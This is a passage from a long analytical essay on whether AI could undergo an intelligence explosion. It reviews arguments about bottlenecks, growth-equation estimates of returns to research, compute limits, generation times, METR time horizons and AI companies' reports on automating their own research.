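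People develop this kind of expertise only when they get good feedback. Weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots get it, but clinical psychologists and stockbrokers usually don't. If machines learn similarly, they could improve much faster at Go or debugging than at choosing research projects, so there may be no single takeoff speed.

Sotala also considers the argument that the world is too unpredictable for much more intelligence to be useful. For example, small errors in a weather forecast grow with time, so forecasting a little further ahead can require far more measurements. He accepts that such limits exist, but replies that there is no reason to think people are close to them. He concludes that we can't rule out AI developing significant abilities within a fairly short time. Evidence from human experts can't support a much stronger conclusion, because it shows how people learn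 with a brain they can't redesign.

### Bottlenecks

Another approach is to look for what would slow self-improvement down. In 2011 Sandberg asked the members of an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. He suggested economic growth, investment, experiments, the complexity of software, the supply of hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel went through the list in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) and argued that none of these limits was likely to prevent an explosion.

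Loosemore and Goertzel count a rise in intelligence to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level as an explosion, even if it takes a century. They decline to define intelligence, saying that a common-sense understanding is enough. But whenever a difficulty becomes serious, they appeal to speed. If a machine's software proves too complex to improve, for example, engineers can run it unchanged on faster hardware. Neurons send signals only about once a millisecond, so moving a brain-like design to electronic circuits might speed it up a thousandfold. A machine that fast could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

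This argument was reasonable for a copy of the brain, but it is much weaker for systems like today's, which already run on electronic chips and so already have that benefit. Engineers may well find ways to run them faster, but the slowness of neurons is no reason to expect another thousandfold speedup.

Loosemore and Goertzel also say that an explosion requires a machine that can understand its own design. They think any true human-level AI would meet this requirement, because some people would understand the design and the machine would have all human abilities. They didn't anticipate builders who understand how they trained a system but not most of what it learned. A machine as capable as those builders might understand itself no better than they do, so the requirement is probably harder to meet than Loosemore and Goertzel thought. It is probably also less important, because the machine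 could still improve by trial and error, as the programming assistant in *Darwin Gödel Machine* did.

Loosemore and Goertzel's best argument is that the speed of experiments probably isn't what limits research now. Research laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, and rarely that nature is too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if science had run out of talent and reached the maximum speed of experiments at the same moment. So more intelligence would probably speed up research, partly by finding quicker experiments. This is convincing, but it shows only that research could go faster than it does now before experiments limited it. That limit could be two or ten times the present speed, and Loosemore and Goertzel need it to be more than a hundred or a thousand times.

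Thorstad explains why even a small bottleneck matters. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Suppose an AI laboratory spends 90% of its time thinking and 10% waiting for experiments to finish. If its researchers thought a thousand times faster, the laboratory would work only about 9.9 times faster. If it spent 1% of its time waiting, it would work about 91 times faster. This calculation doesn't require a definition of intelligence, but someone has to measure how much time the laboratory spends waiting and find out whether clever researchers could reduce it.

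Thorstad's other main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on drug research produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first, and argues that using machines as researchers won't change this because the remaining ideas are harder for anyone to find.

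But machines could change how much research gets done. Sandberg describes a model by Moravec in which knowledge grows steadily and computers get faster exponentially, as in Moore's law, if a fixed number of people do the research. If the computers do the research, each gain in speed brings the next one sooner, and in the model their speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Moravec thought this version too optimistic, but it shows that progress need not slow as problems get harder, because the amount of research may grow faster than the difficulty. The parameter r in more recent growth models measures the balance between growth in research and growth in difficulty.

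Thorstad also argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. He gives the example of world population, which grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that in one 1960 model it reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations later projected that population would level off at around 11 billion. The example is a good warning against extending a curve indefinitely, and it works best against confident predictions of growth through many orders of magnitude, which Thorstad set out to criticise. But by Chan and colleagues' definition, even a burst of growth that soon levelled off could count as an explosion.

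### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that machines might reach the human level. But he asks what it would mean for intelligence to grow by a very large factor. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He thinks anyone who accepts this number should explain what it measures and why a system with more of that quantity would be proportionately better at designing other systems.

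Thorstad also objects to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. He replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. Turing stood out for his ability to design things, and the example gives no reason to think his advantage in that ability was small. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that large gains would continue.

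Thorstad's own argument about performance has a similar problem. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. In chess, the measure is the Elo rating, which is scaled so that a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. An 800-point lead means a ratio of about a hundred to one. If a program's rating rises linearly, its advantage over a fixed opponent therefore grows exponentially. Whether this counts as slow or exponential growth in intelligence depends on which scale one regards as natural, and Thorstad gives no reason to prefer the rating.

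Several of the other arguments also rely on an unstated view of intelligence. Max More assumed that better ideas about intelligence were the limiting factor. Hanson's case against a sudden takeover by one project relied on seeing intelligence as accumulated content, while Yudkowsky's case for one relied on seeing it as good design. Bostrom's example requires a unit that he never defines. Loosemore and Goertzel's figure of a thousand times the human level has a clear meaning only if it refers to speed.

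The arguments about waiting for experiments and about ideas getting harder to find are in a better position because they refer to hours of work, money spent and discoveries made, which people can count without agreeing about what a mind is. These arguments can support either side, depending on the numbers. In 2011 hardly anyone had measured those numbers for AI research, so Loosemore and Goertzel had to rely on laboratories' complaints, and Thorstad later relied on evidence from chips, crops and drugs.

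## Growth models of self-improvement and the measurements behind them

Economists have since begun to measure the quantities that these arguments lacked. They record how many researchers and chips an AI company devotes to research and how fast its software improves, without considering how the software thinks. If the inputs and the rate of improvement are regularly related, economists can calculate what would happen if AI systems replaced the researchers. This is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2013, and it replaces Bostrom's undefined "recalcitrance" with something people can estimate.

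### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, a company gets the same performance from half the computing power. Most models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is how fast A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. λ is the return to parallel research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but λ is usually lower because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, the same number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage gain each year as the software improves.

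Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + s), where s = λ − β

and c is a constant that includes the chips. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c × A^s. If s is positive, growth speeds up as the software gets better, and if s is negative, it slows down.

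Researchers usually report r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when s is positive. Here r is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, which is more than enough to produce the next doubling.

Suppose λ is 1 and r is 1.2. Then β is about 0.83 and s is about 0.17. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17, or about 1.12, so the next doubling takes about 0.89 times as long. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 5.3 and the third 4.8. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 6/(1 − 0.891), or about 55 months, at which point A goes to infinity. If r is 0.8 instead, β is 1.25 and s is −0.25, so each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing but never stops.

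| r | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.0 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12.3 years | 82 years |

All three cases start with a doubling in six months. After one year, the software is about 4.4 times as efficient as at the start if r is 1.2, and about 3.6 times if r is 0.8. The cases would be hard to distinguish using rough early measurements, as would Sandberg's two formulas.

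Like Solomonoff's model, the equation applies only once AI systems do the research, so it concerns takeoff speed and can't give an arrival date.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over some past period. If both tripled every year, r would be 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compares estimates from several groups. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made one for the research group Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Davidson and Tom Houlden made another that year. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024. Ho and Parker Whitfill made two more estimates for Epoch AI in 2025.

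| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which slightly favours an explosion. But three of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, another starts at 1, and the last starts just above it. The estimates also come from periods when people did nearly all the research.

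Another problem with the denominator is that companies acquired chips for experiments even faster than they hired researchers, and some of the progress was presumably due to the chips. Ho and Whitfill calculated that research effort grew about 2.3-fold a year if it consisted only of staff and about 3.2-fold if it included computing power for experiments. Using the higher figure reduces r by about a quarter, which would bring an estimate of 1.26 below 1.

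### Whether computing power would be the bottleneck

In the growth equation, more AI researchers are enough to produce more progress, but in practice researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

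Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, a company with enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

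The answer depends on how computing power is measured. Counting all of it gives an elasticity of 2.58, so chips would not be a bottleneck. Counting experiments at the scale of the leading models gives −0.10, which is within the margin of error of zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Davidson and others who think a software explosion is plausible argue that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that cleverer researchers would choose more informative experiments. This is reasonable if small experiments are a good guide to large ones. Otherwise, more efficient software helps much less, because each new generation of models also makes the relevant experiments bigger.

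Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that gains in AI efficiency depend heavily on scale. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, extended the results to the largest models, and traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed about 2,700-fold, and changes independent of scale contributed only about 2.6-fold. If future improvements are similar, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might discover excellent methods but have too few chips to use them.

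Cunningham and colleagues offer another interpretation. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for ideas that work at large scale. Researchers who knew their supply of chips was fixed might look for different ideas and find them. The historical data can't rule this out, because no leading company has been in that position.

An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

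Companies would also be unlikely to keep their number of chips fixed during an explosion. More capable systems bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not. The loops would be slower than software improvements because factories and data centres take time to build.

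### How long each generation takes

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain helped with the next one immediately. But a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and in August 2026 he showed that it determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

If each generation takes at least a month, only a finite number of generations can fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date. It can still grow extremely fast. If each generation adds the square of the current level, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The continuous version of this rule would reach infinity in a finite time.

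What Ord calls "singular growth", which has a vertical asymptote, requires the generation time to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. When the generation time shrinks fast enough, even small gains per generation produce singular growth, as long as the sum of the gains grows without limit.

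Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can reduce generation times to nearly zero. An AI system can improve the software tools around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower parts change too.

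He therefore considers another course plausible, in which progress is exponential at first, at a rate set by human researchers. It speeds up as AI systems shorten each generation, then becomes exponential again at a much higher rate once the generations can't get any shorter. Eventually it levels off.

This is a good argument against a literal infinity, which few people in the field expected, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. In the example with r at 1.2, the seventeenth doubling is the first to take less than a month, and by then the software is about 65,000 times as efficient as at the start. Ord also points out that if AI made progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. That would count as an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition.

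Ord's results also limit what forecasters can learn from measurements. Suppose capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. The standard equation would lead people to expect an asymptote, but growth could continue in that pattern forever without one. Whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, which nobody can observe in advance. Ord suggests that regulators might require companies to report their generation times.

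### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurement of what AI systems can do is METR's 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which a system succeeds half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. According to the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023.

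METR then ran short of hard enough tasks. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Tadepalli notes that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the test set with estimated lengths of eight hours or more. The trend therefore became hardest to measure as the tasks approached the length of real research projects.

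METR's horizon also covers only tasks that have clear goals and can be marked automatically, whereas a researcher often has to decide what the goal should be. Ord compares the measure to an engineer's "mean time between failures". A system that never failed at these tasks would have an infinite horizon but might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new examples. A rapidly rising horizon is good evidence of progress on well-defined tasks but weaker evidence about the rest of AI research.

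### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli uses the horizons to correct what he sees as a mistake in the standard equation. Because the equation adds up research labour, it implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds it implausible, for example, that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

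He separates two kinds of progress. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and "efficiency" is how much work they do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so rapid progress on some can't fully make up for slow progress on the rest.

If only efficiency improves, people are left doing the remaining tasks at human speed and hold everything up. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. An explosion needs both of the following ratios to be above 1:

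r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = g_α / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort, g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, and g_α is the rate at which the share of tasks only people can do shrinks. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

His central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research effort about 2.4-fold, which makes r_E about 1.07. To estimate g_α, he assumes that AI systems can do every research task shorter than their time horizon, and that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those of METR's longer tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. This makes r_C about 3.45, so efficiency seems more likely than capability to prevent an explosion.

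All the inputs are uncertain, so he drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

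Tadepalli's 49% is the share of draws that produced an explosion, using ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion and that other reasonable choices would change it a great deal. His figure for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates. Using only the one he trusts most, from the falling price of running models, would raise r_E to about 1.36. Using only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale would lower it to about 0.1. If he counted computing power for experiments as research effort, r_E would be 0.8.

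His treatment of capability also relies on little data, since the 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of experiments would slow AI researchers, and this omission makes an explosion look more likely than it should. Two other simplifications make an explosion look less likely, because the model excludes a complete takeover of research by AI and treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient.

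The calculation is still useful because it shows what to measure. If Tadepalli's model is roughly right, companies could reduce much of the uncertainty by publishing how fast the cost of running their AI systems is falling at a fixed level of performance, and how much of that fall comes from better software.

### What the companies report about their own research

AI companies have published other figures instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. Cunningham and colleagues cite its finding that the amount of code merged per engineer per day had risen roughly eightfold since 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and AI systems may write code that people wouldn't have bothered to write.

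In September, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic produced a more ambitious measure. They divided the company's research on models into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of the work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. It has also said that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

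These two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the whole process would run only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, a company would have to halve the time the work takes. An index like Anthropic's can therefore rise sharply well before progress speeds up much. Progress could also speed up before the index rises much, since Claude may speed up work that people still lead.

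OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company must find those programmers useful, but the share can't have started above 1%. In September, it announced an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

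Estimates of AI's overall effect on productivity vary widely. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about fourfold in a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. These self-reports may be inaccurate. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real problems, with AI allowed or forbidden at random. They thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging how tools affect their own work.

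### How strong the feedback loop is

Takeoff speed depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to what AI already contributes. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether there would be self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests on one scale.

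They estimate that software has to become about 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point, and that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. This means r is about 1, so 15% more research effort would produce the 15% gain. The loop can therefore sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with actual progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI made almost no difference to researchers' productivity at the time of the earlier model and now makes them four times as productive, productivity rose by an average of about 9% per point. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold rise. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not strong enough over this period.

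The conclusion is less secure for the present, because recent gains may be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, it would have been about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

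The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. If growth were tenfold and research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below their estimate of the actual gain. Their calculation is therefore best seen as a first attempt to identify the right quantity. In a research note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the figures very loose and says that an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

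An acceleration might also be brief, because AI systems could greatly improve one part of the training process while another part stayed the same. If each part uses half of the computing power, reducing one part's use to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. They also expect progress to be fastest in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and this progress might have little effect on the wider economy.

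*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the strength of the self-improvement loop with a "reproduction number". Like Fermi's k, it has a threshold at 1, above which the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI systems to the next. The number depends on both how much AI helps with research and how fast research gets harder, so no particular level of capability marks the threshold. An industry could cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress could also be very rapid while the number was below 1, for example because companies were buying more chips, so rapid progress alone is weak evidence that an explosion has begun.

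### Whether the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started", and he and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have since said that the singularity has begun. Yet Clark also helped write *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026 and which says of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also joined Hinton and Bengio in the September paper by Chan and colleagues, which says the threshold for an explosion is close but has not been reached.

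Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in terminology. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects terms for these ideas from more than twenty works, from Good onwards. Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can design its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity begins to compound. Anthropic's "not there yet" refers to full autonomy. Altman described what he saw in 2025 as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

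Recursive self-improvement has clearly begun if the term means, as Ord uses it, that AI contributes in any way to better AI. A stricter definition requires an AI system that can build its successor without people, and nobody claims to have one. "Singularity" also has more than one meaning. Vinge meant a point beyond which our old models of the world no longer work, while the economist William Nordhaus meant economic growth of more than 20% a year, far above the present rate. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, which Ord thinks is very hard to achieve.

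But even if everyone agreed on the definitions and used self-sustaining acceleration as the test, they would still disagree about how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been too weak so far, while someone who trusts the fastest estimates of software progress could conclude that it is already strong enough. Better data from the companies could show who is right.

People also disagree about what will happen next. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Someone who expects a shortage of chips or human judgement to slow research can accept everything Clark says about the present and still think his estimate is much too high. The claim that the singularity has begun is partly a prediction that the loop will keep getting stronger, which can't be established by evidence that AI writes most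 of a company's code.

### What the models assume about intelligence

The models don't define intelligence, but each depends on an assumption about what more of it would do. In the basic equation, software that is twice as efficient counts as twice as many researchers of the same ability. A system that became better at thinking would therefore have to be counted as a larger number of ordinary thinkers. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for research as a whole but keeps it for individual tasks, where he treats doing a task brilliantly as the same as doing it adequately at a lower cost.

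In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues represent the trade-off between quality and quantity with a single number, γ. Estimates of γ range from about 0.15 to 0.3, so a model that scores one point higher is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. Each point increases research effort by γ multiplied by the share of the research budget that the company spends on running AI researchers.

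With γ at 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half of its research budget on AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. It couldn't reach the threshold with γ at 0.15, even if it spent the entire budget on them. In this version of the model, whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how many ordinary researchers a slightly better one is worth. A theory of the mind might answer that question. The existing estimates combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

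Cunningham and colleagues admit that the "returns to intelligence" are poorly understood, but hope to avoid the problem by measuring how research output changes when researchers get better models. A company could, for example, randomly give some teams the new model and others the old one. This would work without a theory of those returns, and is probably the best way to find out how strong the self-improvement loop is today.

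The measurement would apply only to existing models, though. To predict takeoff speed, a forecaster has to extend it to systems far more capable than any tested so far, and the basic equation does this by treating λ and β as constant. Forecasters have nothing like Fermi's physics for predicting whether r will be the same after ten more doublings of software efficiency.
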